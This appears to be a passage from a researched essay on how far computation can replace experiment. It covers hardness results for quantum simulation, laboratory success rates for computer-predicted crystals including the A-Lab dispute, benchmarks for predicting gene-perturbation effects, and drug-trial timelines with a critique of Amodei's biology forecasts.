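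In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved a similar result about DFT, showing that a fast method for computing the exact functional for every possible density would also solve every problem in QMA quickly. If no fast method can solve every problem in QMA, as is usually believed, then no functional can be exact, universal and fast to compute.

In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf went further and proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible infinitely large material, whether it has a spectral gap. The spectral gap is the difference between the lowest and second-lowest energies of a whole system, which is not the same as a semiconductor's band gap. Their proof designs a material whose lowest-energy state records the steps of a computer program, so that whether a gap exists depends on whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that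 no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

These theorems are about worst cases. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is also hard in the worst case, yet in 2006 mathematicians found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points in a microchip layout. The worst cases for electrons are similarly unusual. Schuch and Verstraete's proof uses magnetic fields arranged to encode a hard problem, and the 2015 theorem needs an infinite material with very artificial interactions. For any finite sample, a computer could in principle calculate the gap to any chosen precision, but it might take far too long.

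There is also a physical reason to expect easier cases in the laboratory. If the lowest-energy state of a particular material were extremely hard to find, the material itself would probably not reach it either. Molten glass, for example, cools into a disordered solid instead of a lower-energy crystal. The lowest energies that matter in practice are mostly ones that materials reach within a reasonable time. However, materials reach them through quantum mechanics, and an ordinary computer may not be able to simulate that process quickly. The argument is therefore more encouraging for quantum computers than for ordinary ones.

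The theorems therefore can't show that a useful material is hard to simulate, and we also can't conclude from the easy cases that most useful materials are easy. Past successes make simulation look easier than it is because, as Wolfram points out, much of science and technology developed around systems that people could calculate. Engineers can often choose a material that is easy to simulate, but doctors have to work with human cells even if those are hard to simulate.

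In chemistry, researchers searched for an accurate general density functional for more than 60 years, and the trade-off between computing time and accuracy seemed fixed until machine-learned functionals improved on it. Automated research could find more such shortcuts, since most of that work needs only computers. But each new method must still be tested on systems outside its training data, and where no feasible calculation is accurate enough to serve as a reference, the test requires a measurement. Luise and colleagues write that computer searches for new molecules and materials often send too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

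## How often do materials predicted by computer form in the laboratory?

Chemists trying to make computer-predicted crystals have reported success rates from zero to 94 percent. The rates differ mainly because researchers used different criteria to choose candidates and to judge success. A strict recent test of candidates from the large public databases produced one new compound for about every eleven attempts.

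### What "stable" means in a database

Computers have proposed more than ten times as many inorganic crystals as chemists have made, according to *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025). In 2023, Google DeepMind used its neural network GNoME to help predict up to 2.2 million stable crystals. GNoME's developers matched only 736 of them to crystals that other laboratories had made, but nobody had tried to make most of the rest, so this isn't a success rate.

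A database labels a compound stable if no mixture of other substances with the same atoms has a lower computed energy. Suppose that elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with an energy of −0.40 eV per atom relative to the pure elements. Someone proposes A₃B, with a computed energy of −0.22 eV per atom. The same four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of A over. Half the atoms would then be in AB, so the energy of the mixture is

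½ × (−0.40) + ½ × 0 = −0.20 eV per atom

A₃B is lower by 0.02 eV, or 20 millielectronvolts (meV), per atom, so it counts as stable. But if someone later finds A₂B at −0.36 eV per atom, three quarters of the atoms could go into that compound, and the mixture would have an energy of

¾ × (−0.36) + ¼ × 0 = −0.27 eV per atom

A₃B would then be unstable by 50 meV per atom. The lowest energies available at each composition form a boundary called the convex hull, so A₃B would lie 50 meV per atom above the hull.

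*Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a vanadium bromide, VBr₅, that looked stable compared with the vanadium bromides in the Materials Project, a widely used database. Adding other computed vanadium bromides to the comparison put VBr₅ 29 meV above the hull.

Even with a complete list of competitors, the calculation is subject to DFT's errors and usually describes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. It leaves out the effects of heat and the time a material takes to change form. Graphite has a lower energy than diamond at ordinary pressure, so diamond lies above the hull, but it lasts because its atoms rearrange far too slowly to notice. Prein and colleagues point out that the Materials Project lists 21 structures of silica within 10 meV of the hull, but cristobalite, the second most common form, is not one of them.

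A stable compound may also have no practical recipe. The ingredients may first form a different compound that doesn't react further. Lambard (2026), in *Beyond Structure*, adds that some recipes need ingredients that are unavailable, explosive or toxic, or temperatures and pressures that ordinary equipment can't reach.

### A test of 34 predictions

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 three-element compounds from three databases, all on or near the hull in at least one of them. They melted the elements together with an electric arc under argon, several times for 15 to 30 seconds, and then heated some samples at 1,000°C for a week. They identified the products by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged.

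| Result | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Ordered structure that at least one database predicted | 6 |
| Another ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| Related structure in which different elements seem to share sites | 10 |
| Another solid with shared sites | 1 |
| Mixture of other substances | 11 |
| Predicted structure absent, product not identified | 4 |

Of the eight compounds in the first two rows, only three were entirely new: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. A fourth, YCoSi₃, formed a previously unreported structure, but not the predicted one. A 1974 paper had already listed its composition. Three more were known compounds, as the researchers discovered only after searching the literature more thoroughly. The last, YAl₃Cu₂, has a structure that chemists already knew from the same three elements in different proportions.

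The 34 attempts produced three new compounds, a success rate of 9 percent, but with so few attempts the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 24 percent. The success rate also depended strongly on how the researchers had picked the candidates. None of the ten candidates from systems with no known three-element compound formed. Three of the 16 from systems with exactly one such compound formed, and these were the three new compounds. Of the eight picked partly for a low predicted risk of shared sites, five formed, but three of those were the already known compounds.

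A failure in this test doesn't prove that a compound can't exist, since another method might produce it. However, many of the predictions were already doubtful. Of the 31 candidates listed in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. For Ti₂Pt₈Ge and Ti₂Pt₈Si, the values in two databases differed by about 100 meV per atom, so at least one must be wrong.

### Why atoms share sites

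Apart from samples that separated into other substances, the largest group of identified failures had roughly the predicted framework but the wrong atoms at some sites. In the predicted crystal of Hf₂MoIr, hafnium fills half the sites, and molybdenum and iridium fill the rest in a regular pattern. In the real sample, hafnium mostly occupied its predicted sites, but molybdenum and iridium showed no regular pattern, which chemists call compositional disorder.

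Heat favours disorder because there are many more random arrangements than regular ones. If two elements share a set of sites equally and at random, the free energy, which decides what is stable at a given temperature, falls by

*kT* ln 2

per shared site, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000°C this is 76 meV. Half the sites in Hf₂MoIr are shared, so disorder is worth up to 38 meV per atom. The regular arrangement would need an energy at least that much lower than the random one to win at 1,000°C. At room temperature it would need an advantage of only 9 meV, but atoms in a cold solid barely move, so a crystal that is disordered when it cools usually stays disordered. Hf₂MoIr was still disordered after its week at 1,000°C.

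Diffraction can't always show whether a compound's atoms are ordered as predicted or disordered. An ordered structure adds extra peaks, and Di Gianluca and colleagues could see that one of these was missing for Hf₂MoIr. But iron and cobalt atoms scatter X-rays almost identically, so in the two compounds containing both, the extra peaks would be at most 0.04 percent as high as the strongest peak. For these two compounds and one other, the data fit the predicted structure as well as the disordered one, so the number of successes in the first row of the table could be as high as nine instead of six.

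About half the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of known inorganic crystals, have some disorder of this kind. Databases of predictions leave it out because a DFT calculation needs a definite atom at every site. Two elements that share 32 sites equally can be arranged in about 600 million ways. Many of these arrangements are equivalent by symmetry, but too many remain to run a calculation on each one for every candidate.

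### Why other tests gave different rates

The best result comes from Gautier, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction and accelerated laboratory discovery of previously unknown 18-electron ABX compounds*. They studied one family of compounds, which contain three elements in equal amounts and have 18 outer electrons in total. Chemists had made 83 of the 483 possible combinations, and DFT predicted that 54 of the other 400 would be stable. The team attempted 16 of the 54, by Di Gianluca and colleagues' count, and made 15. All 15 had the predicted structure, although only six were free of other substances. The team also tried to make nine compounds that they had predicted to be unstable, and none formed. No other test described here included such a check.

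Gautier and colleagues had the advantage of working with a family that chemists understood well. They also calculated the competing substances themselves and passed over many candidates that were only barely stable. Their six purest products lie at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the eight compounds that formed in Di Gianluca and colleagues' test. Most of the 15 are also unlikely to be disordered, according to a model that Di Gianluca and colleagues applied to them later. The 94 percent success rate shows how well DFT can predict under good conditions, but it probably wouldn't hold for database entries picked at random.

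At the other extreme, Narayan, Rubeck and colleagues (2015), in *Computational and experimental investigation for new transition metal selenides and sulfides*, looked for new sulfides and selenides in 27 three-element systems with no known compounds. None of the 15 candidates they tried formed. They had expected a low rate, because they deliberately accepted candidates up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. Only 40 percent of the known compounds of this kind lie on the computed hull, so a stricter limit would have excluded many real ones. They estimated the chance that a candidate within a limit ε is real as

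P(real | within ε) = P(within ε | real) × *N*ₛ/(*N*₀ + *α*ε)

*N*ₛ is the number of real compounds expected in each system (assumed to be 2), *N*₀ is the number of candidates below the hull (about 5), and *α* is the number of extra candidates for each electronvolt added to the limit (100 to 200). With a limit of 0.1 eV, about 84 percent of real compounds would qualify, but only 5 to 10 percent of the candidates would be real. At those rates, 15 attempts would all fail 21 to 46 percent of the time, so the result is not very surprising. With a limit of zero, 20 percent of the candidates would be real, but the list would miss half the real compounds.

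The loose limit doesn't explain every failure. LaFeSe₂, the most stable prediction at 176 meV per atom below the hull, also didn't form. Narayan and colleagues argue that DFT errors are large enough to explain such cases, but their synthesis methods may also have been unsuitable.

Prein and colleagues used a learned model to choose 24 oxides from more than four million computed structures and tried to make them in three days. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles and couldn't be analysed. Seven of the other 16 contained their target, but Di Gianluca and colleagues report that chemists had already made six of those seven compounds. The only new one, a form of Y₂MnFeO₆, made up 3.3 percent of its sample.

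### The A-Lab dispute

The largest and most controversial test took place at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. Its robots mix and heat powders, and its software analyzes the diffraction patterns and changes the recipe if the target hasn't formed. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. They chose the targets from the Materials Project and checked them against Google DeepMind's calculations.

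In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the diffraction data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They focused on 36 products that A-Lab had classed as full successes. For 24 of these, the prediction was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and the data showed no evidence of that order. In 18 cases the proposed structure fitted the data very poorly, and three compounds were already in the catalogue. Some products had more than one problem. Five of the supposed discoveries were lead antimony oxides, whose disordered versions chemists had described in the 1980s.

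Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they don't claim that their own fits are final. For some of the lead compounds, X-rays could hardly have detected the predicted order even if it was there. They argue that a known compound is the simpler explanation, so anyone who claims a new one has to rule out the known one.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that the training data had included by mistake, reanalysed the patterns by hand, and confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes. Outside reviewers checked this analysis. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, counting partly disordered versions of a target as successes. The paper's title no longer includes the word "novel".

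The two groups were partly answering different questions. The corrected result is evidence that the robots could usually make something close to a requested compound. It doesn't show how often a predicted ordered structure forms, or how often the product is new.

| Test | Candidates | Attempted | Formed as predicted | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | One well-understood family | 16 | 15 | 15 |
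| Narayan and colleagues | Sulfides and selenides with a loose energy limit | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Szymanski and colleagues, corrected | Materials Project targets, including oxides and phosphates | 57 | 36, including partly disordered versions | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein and colleagues | Oxides chosen by a learned model | 24, of which 16 gave usable data | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | Metallic and other compounds from three databases | 34 | 6 | 3 |

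The same problem has since affected a generative model, a neural network that proposes crystals instead of choosing from a list. Microsoft's MatterGen proposed TaCr₂O₆, and its developers synthesized a disordered version to demonstrate the model. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) showed that the synthesized compound was essentially a material first described in 1971, which was also in MatterGen's training data. The automatic novelty check had missed the match, partly because the predicted structure was ordered and the known material is disordered.

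### Filters that could raise the success rate

In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on known crystals to estimate the probability of disorder from a chemical formula alone. Di Gianluca and colleagues applied this model to their candidates. It gave 14 of the 34 a probability of disorder above 50 percent, and none of those 14 formed as predicted. The model cannot predict which elements will share a site, so it helps chemists avoid bad candidates but not work out what will form instead.

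Di Gianluca and colleagues then combined three conditions: a disorder probability below 20 percent, an energy below the hull in one database, and dynamical stability, which means that any small shift of the atoms raises the energy. A structure without dynamical stability will collapse into another arrangement. Eight of the 11 candidates that met all three conditions formed an ordered compound, and none of the other 23 did.

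This perfect split probably overstates how well the filter would work on new candidates, because the researchers found it in the same 34 results. ZrPt₅Si has a disorder probability that rounds to 20 percent, so a slightly stricter limit would have excluded one of the three new compounds. Some of the known compounds that passed may also have been in the disorder model's training data. Counting only new compounds, the filter would have raised the success rate from one in 11 attempts to three in 11.

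Prein and colleagues trained their model to identify which computed crystals someone had already made. In a test on crystals it hadn't seen, 76 percent of those it picked had been made, compared with 53 percent for a simple rule that accepts anything within 50 meV of the hull. Both methods found about 80 percent of the crystals that had been made. An earlier version used only composition, and none of its nine candidates formed in the laboratory. The improved version tends to pick crystals that resemble known ones, which may be why most of its successes weren't new. Chemists who want unfamiliar materials may have to accept more failures.

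Another approach is to check stability more strictly. An and colleagues started with 894 crystals that an earlier project had called stable. They removed those containing rare-earth elements, which DFT handles poorly, along with duplicates, known materials and two faulty entries, leaving 603. Of these, 298 were still stable when compared with a fuller list of competing materials, and 166 of those passed two tests of dynamical stability, one at absolute zero and one in a nanosecond-long simulation of the hot crystal. A more accurate functional reduced the number to 109. For example, it correctly ruled out NiCl₃, which the simpler functional had predicted to be stable, although the only known stable nickel chloride is NiCl₂.

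An and colleagues recommend 25 of the 109 as the best targets, favouring systems in which researchers have already explored many competing compounds. They report no attempts to make these targets, so the filter's effect on the success rate is unknown. The filter also doesn't test for disorder, which caused many of the failures in the laboratory.

### After the synthesis

A compound that forms in the laboratory must still be tested to see whether it is useful. MatterGen's developers wanted a material that strongly resists compression. They measured their sample's bulk modulus, the standard gauge of this resistance, at 169 gigapascals, while Juelsholt cites 181 for the closely related material that chemists already knew. Properties calculated for an ordered crystal may also not hold if the crystal that forms is disordered. The University of Bayreuth reports that this problem could affect the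 vast majority of materials in one database that Jakob and colleagues examined.

Lambard says that measuring a sample's structure, defects and grain shapes is often the slowest and most manual part of the work, and warns that a recipe that works for milligrams may fail at a larger scale. A large batch heats unevenly, for instance, so its centre may react at a different temperature from its surface.

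Ageing takes even longer to measure. Engineers often speed it up with heat, using the Arrhenius formula, in which a reaction with an energy barrier *E* runs faster at temperature *T*₂ than at *T*₁ by a factor of

exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

Suppose a solar-cell material has to last 20 years at 25°C, and the reaction that degrades it has an energy barrier of 0.7 eV. The material would degrade 96 times as fast at 85°C, so a 76-day test at that temperature would be enough. But if the barrier is 0.5 eV, the factor is only 26, and the same test covers little more than five years. Nobody has measured the barrier for a new material, and measuring it requires ageing samples at several temperatures. Even then, a different reaction may dominate at 25°C.

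### What prediction still saves

*Discovery of Crystalline Inorganic Solids in the Digital Age* (Antypov, Vasylenko and colleagues, 2025) describes predictions as candidates for the laboratory, not discoveries. A good list of candidates can still save a lot of work. If Gautier and colleagues' predictions are right for the whole family, a chemist picking at random from the 400 missing compounds would need about seven attempts to make one. Gautier and colleagues, using the predictions, needed barely more than one attempt per compound. An experienced chemist would do better than random, so the real saving is smaller.

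Prediction can also direct chemists to combinations of elements that nobody has explored. *A Map of the Inorganic Ternary Metal Nitrides* (2018) used calculations to find promising combinations of nitrogen with two metals. The team then made new nitrides in seven unexplored combinations, whereas the historical rate for the whole field was about 3.3 a year. A predicted structure also makes the product easier to identify. Gautier and colleagues could calculate the product's diffraction pattern in advance and use it to pick the product out of a mixture, even when the other substances were unknown.

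Improving the predictions doesn't always make the search for new materials more efficient. Narayan and colleagues knew of a more accurate method, quantum Monte Carlo, that would have removed many of their false candidates. In 2015 it was slower than their experiments, so they suggested that it might be more efficient to test the candidates in the furnace and accept the extra failures.

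## Why does biology still depend on cells, animals and patients?

Biologists can compute the shape of most proteins, but they can't reliably predict how a cell will react when someone turns down one of its genes, or whether a drug will help a patient. They still answer those questions with experiments, the slowest of which take years.

### What makes living things hard to simulate

Statins, the common cholesterol drugs, show several of the difficulties at once. A statin blocks an enzyme that liver cells use to make cholesterol. The cells compensate by taking more cholesterol out of the blood, so the blood level falls within weeks. Arteries then clog more slowly, and over several years fewer people have heart attacks.

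To simulate a statin's effects from the molecule upwards, a researcher would need to know how much of each relevant protein a liver cell contains and how fast each one reacts. Nobody has measured most of those numbers in a living person. The simulation would also have to link molecular binding, which takes a fraction of a second, with the narrowing of an artery over decades, and allow for differences between people. For example, one common gene variant slows the liver's uptake of simvastatin, and people with two copies have a much higher risk of muscle damage at high doses.

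Without a trustworthy simulation, researchers have to wait to see how a disease progresses in patients. The 1994 trial that showed simvastatin saves lives followed 4,444 heart patients for a median of 5.4 years, because the difference in deaths took that long to become clear. Researchers could have measured the drug's effect on cholesterol within weeks, but that effect doesn't always predict whether patients will live longer. Pfizer's torcetrapib lowered "bad" cholesterol and greatly raised "good" cholesterol, yet the company stopped a trial of about 15,000 patients in 2006 because more patients were dying with the drug than without it. The final count was 93 deaths with torcetrapib and 59 without.

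### Where biology is chaotic

The clearest demonstrations of chaos in biology come from populations. Flour beetles eat their own eggs and pupae, and in 1997 Costantino and colleagues used this to drive laboratory populations from steady to cyclical to chaotic. They did so by controlling how many adults died and how many new ones joined, and the results matched the predictions of a three-equation model. In 2008 Benincà and colleagues reported on a plankton community from the Baltic Sea that they had kept in constant conditions for more than six years. Each species' numbers still fluctuated enormously, and forecasts failed after 15 to 30 days. Heart cells can become chaotic too. In 1981 Guevara, Glass and Shrier applied regular electrical pulses to clumps of heart cells from chick embryos, and at some pulse rates the cells beat irregularly, much as a simple chaotic equation predicts.

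Chaos doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to predicting what a drug or a gene does. If it were, repeating an experiment on the same kind of cell would give a different average result each time. But *How did we get a regression model to the top*, a blog post from Turbine, a company that simulates cells, reports that some computer predictions of gene effects now agree with an experiment almost as well as a repeat of the experiment does. The predictions that fail do so mostly because they lack information about the cell, which has thousands of unmeasured parts.

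### Why AlphaFold worked

AlphaFold is designed for a well-posed problem, predicting the position of each atom in a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Many proteins fold into much the same shape in a crystal as in a cell, so one careful measurement of such a protein's shape holds in almost any setting.

Laboratories had collected those answers in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. It held about 170,000 structures when Google DeepMind trained the second version of AlphaFold in 2020. If Duraisamy's guess of 100,000 PhD-years is right, each structure took about seven months of someone's work on average.

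Evolution supplied a second kind of data. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other. Comparing versions of a protein from thousands of species therefore gives clues about which parts touch, which AlphaFold learned to use. Researchers could also measure progress reliably, because every two years since 1994 teams had competed to predict structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published.

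AlphaFold is weaker on questions its training data doesn't cover, such as how a single mutation affects a protein's stability. Biologists also can't tell from a protein's shape alone what happens to a cell when a drug blocks that protein. The effect depends on the cell's other proteins, which differ between a neuron and a liver cell.

### Predicting the effect of a gene

A cell copies its active genes into RNA, so counting RNA molecules shows roughly how active each gene is. In a perturbation experiment, biologists turn a gene up or down and measure how the activity of the other genes changes. If a trained model could predict the results, researchers could search for drug targets without growing the cells.

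Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven neural networks on this task. Five were foundation models, which are trained on a huge general dataset and then adapted to particular jobs. The main test used leukaemia cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The networks learned from all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs.

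Their competitor was a formula that adds up the separate effects of genes A and B:

activity with both = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither

If another gene's activity, on a logarithmic scale, is 5 in untreated cells, 6 when A is turned up and 4.5 when B is turned up, the formula predicts 6 + 4.5 − 5 = 5.5 when both are turned up. The formula had a smaller average error than any of the seven networks.

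One reason is that the effects usually add up. Only about 4 percent of the measurements (5,035 of 124,000) clearly departed from the sum. The formula cannot predict those departures, which are often the most interesting results, so the networks had a chance to do better there. But none of them identified the departures more accurately than a rule that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

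In a second test, the networks had to predict the effect of turning down a gene that had not been perturbed in the training data. None consistently beat the average effect of all the perturbations seen in training. The best predictions came from a simple linear model first trained on perturbation experiments in a different type of cell. Training on millions of undisturbed cells helped much less. Learned weather models may have the same weakness when used to predict the effects of an intervention.

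The study used only four datasets, all from cell lines that divide indefinitely, and no single study can rule out better networks. But other studies have found similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports that a simple method outperformed the best neural networks at Pfizer. *Systema* (2025) found that simple averages did about as well as established methods across ten datasets.

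Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) mentions a rebuttal that attributes the models' scores to miscalibrated metrics. This is plausible because most genes barely react to any one perturbation, so a metric that averages over all genes can reward a model for predicting almost no change. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites several newer comparisons in which foundation models do better on other metrics, and describes the question as open.

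Other scores can make the networks look more accurate than they are. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, ran a contest to predict the effects of turning down genes in human embryonic stem cells. *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that one team showed it could improve one of the three scores just by making the predicted changes larger. On another score, the average error, almost every model did worse than the baseline. The winners combined a neural network with plain statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in earlier experiments.

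### The virtual cells of 2026

The Arc Institute made its second contest harder by asking entrants for predictions in cell types they had never seen perturbed. *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (Arc Institute, 2026) explains that this is closer to what biologists need, because many human cells are almost impossible to experiment on. Some are too rare, some don't multiply outside the body, and some diseased cells don't behave in a dish as they do in a patient.

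Entrants in the Arc virtual cell competition received measurements of undisturbed cells and had to predict the effects of turning down 300 genes in each of three cell lines. They could use any other data they liked. According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, biologists had already turned down 277 of the 300 genes in a widely studied leukaemia line. The top five teams all took measured effects like these from other cells and adjusted them for the new ones. They included the drug company Xaira's team, which placed third and had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells.

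The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.44, while the next six teams scored between 0.31 and 0.34. Illumina (2026) attributes its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of perturbation experiments covering more than 200 disease-related cell lines. Second place went to two independent researchers with no laboratory, who cleaned up and combined 222 public datasets from 128 studies. Good software can therefore extract a lot from old experiments, although Illumina's lead suggests that new ones may be worth more.

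DeepTech深科技 also reports Arc's analysis of the models' errors. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, real responses to turning down the same gene in different cell types averaged 0.55, while the responses predicted by the ten leading models scored 0.77 to 0.89. The models had learned what cells have in common but not enough about how they differ. They also predicted too many changes. Turning down a gene typically caused significant changes in 22 to 44 others, but Illumina's model predicted about 500, so more than 90 percent of its predictions would be wrong even if they included every real change. Scores were markedly lower for a brain-tumour cell line in which the real effects were larger.

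David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said at the award ceremony that the models so far add little to a direct measurement in another cell line. They can still help researchers choose their next experiment, but replacing experiments would take far more data. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form 200 million pairs. Testing each pair in a thousand cells of a single type would take 200 billion cells, so a billion cells would cover half a percent of the pairs. Turbine adds that RNA is only a "fingerprint" of the cell's internal state, so even a complete set of RNA measurements would leave out some of what matters.

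### From target to approval

Drug development begins with a target, usually a protein that researchers think contributes to a disease. Identifying one may take decades of basic biology. The table shows what typically follows, using estimates that Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010. The last column is a judgement about what the time is spent on.

| Stage | Duration | Success rate | What limits the speed |
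|---|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that affect the target | 1 year | 80% | Mostly design and screening, which computation can shorten |
| Develop the most promising ones | 1.5 years | 75% | Rounds of design, synthesis and testing; better predictions mean fewer rounds |
| Refine the best candidate | 2 years | 85% | The same |
| Test safety in animals | 1 year | 69% | Time for harm to appear |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, usually in healthy people | 1.5 years | 54% | Recruitment and observation |
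| Phase 2: first evidence that it works in patients | 2.5 years | 34% | Recruitment and the course of the disease |
| Phase 3: large comparison with a placebo or another treatment | 2.5 years | 70% | Recruitment, the course of the disease and follow-up |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 years | 91% | Paperwork and analysis, which computation can shorten |

The whole process takes 13.5 years, and multiplying the success rates gives about 4 percent, or one approved drug for every 24 projects. Of the drugs that enter human trials, about 12 percent win approval. Another estimate, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), puts the success rates at about 70, 33 and 25 to 30 percent for the three trial phases, as quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The Phase 3 figure is surprisingly low, since industry studies usually find that more than half of drugs pass that phase.

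Even if AI made the first three stages instantaneous, development would still take nine years. Better predictions could help more by preventing failures. Raising the Phase 2 success rate from 34 to 68 percent would double approvals from the same number of trials, even though each drug would take just as long. But this requires predicting whether blocking a target will help patients, which is much harder than predicting whether a molecule will bind to it.

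### AI-designed drugs in trials

By October 2026 the FDA had approved no drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that blocks TYK2, an enzyme that relays immune signals. Its Phase 3 trials began in late 2023, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected decision date. On that schedule, Phase 3 trials and FDA review alone will have taken more than three years. People dispute whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

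Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has a stronger claim because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose its target and to design the molecule. The company reports that it took about 18 months to reach a candidate ready for animal safety tests, compared with 4.5 years for the first three stages in the table. In a Phase 2 trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so larger trials will have to confirm the result.

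In the most careful count of results, which is now rather old, Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 had passed Phase 2. With so few drugs, the true Phase 2 rate could be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if AI were better at designing safe molecules than at choosing targets. For example, an eczema treatment from BenevolentAI proved safe in a 2023 trial but relieved neither itching nor inflammation.

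### A century of biology in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners would achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in the next 50 to 100. He imagines these systems directing laboratories, inventing new methods and running many projects at once, so his prediction doesn't rely on simulation replacing experiments.

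Amodei's argument starts with tools such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He estimates that biologists make about one such discovery a year and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. He thinks AI could increase the rate at least tenfold, because a small number of people make most of the discoveries, often on small budgets and often years later than they could have. For example, biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool.

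Cleverer researchers might well have shortened that delay, but they couldn't have eliminated it. In 2005, biologists worked out what CRISPR was for when they found that it contained fragments of virus DNA, which they could recognize only because other laboratories had already sequenced the viruses. A new tool also takes time to become a treatment. Researchers published the editing method in 2012, and the first CRISPR therapy, for two inherited blood disorders, won approval in 2023.

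The tenfold figure also depends on other sources of progress keeping pace with the tools. If tools drive half of progress and only that half speeds up tenfold, total progress speeds up 5.5-fold, and ten years bring 55 years of progress. If most of the rest follows from the tools, as Amodei expects, the total could be higher.

His next premise is that most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI systems can work on them in parallel. This is convincing for laboratory work. If an experiment on cells takes two weeks, a lab could run 260 rounds in a row in ten years, far more than a human team usually completes, and many such series can run side by side. Clinical trials are harder to run in parallel because testing ten times as many drugs at once would require ten times as many volunteers, unless each trial became smaller.

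Amodei thinks trials could become smaller because they are slow mainly when drugs barely work. Statistics supports him on this point. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average benefit Δ, when results vary between patients with a standard deviation σ, each group in a trial needs about

*n* = 16σ²/Δ²

patients. If blood pressure readings vary by 15 units, a drug that lowers them by 2 units needs 900 patients per group, while one that lowers them by 10 needs only 36.

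Even a drug that works very well needs a large trial to test its safety. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, a trial has to treat 3,000 people. For long-term treatment of conditions that aren't life-threatening, international guidelines ask for about 1,500 people in total, with at least 100 of them treated for a year. In an earlier trial of zasocitinib, about two thirds of patients on the higher doses improved greatly, compared with 6 percent on the placebo. A trial with fewer than 20 patients per group could have shown that difference, but Phase 3 still enrolled more than a thousand.

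Even a very effective drug or vaccine can need a large or long trial. Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 as an example of speed. They won approval in nine months, and he thinks it should have taken about two. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine prevented 95 percent of cases, but its main trial needed about 44,000 people because only a small fraction of them would catch the virus in the following months. The trial finished in under four months because the virus was spreading quickly. Even if a drug prevented Alzheimer's disease equally well, researchers would have to follow healthy people for years to find out.

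Amodei himself doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one, because experiments take time, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and researchers need a certain number of rounds of experiments to learn what they can't deduce. By his own estimates, a drug would take about a year to go through trials and approval and would need "a few tries" to get right, so three tries in a row would take three years.

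Human trials and review now take about eight years, too long to complete even one attempt in five years or two successive attempts in ten. Amodei's forecast for medicine requires cutting those eight years to something like one. That seems possible for infections and skin diseases, where patients improve or fall ill within weeks. For slow diseases, it would require an early measurement that reliably predicts the later outcome, and torcetrapib shows how badly a plausible one can fail. Researchers would have to wait for the real outcome at least once to check that such a measurement works.

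Ageing is the extreme case. Amodei says AI might double the human lifespan to about 150 years, but acknowledges that this would probably need reliable early signs of ageing. A drug might delay those signs within ten years, but nobody could confirm in that time that it lets people live to 150.

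## What must engineers still build and test?

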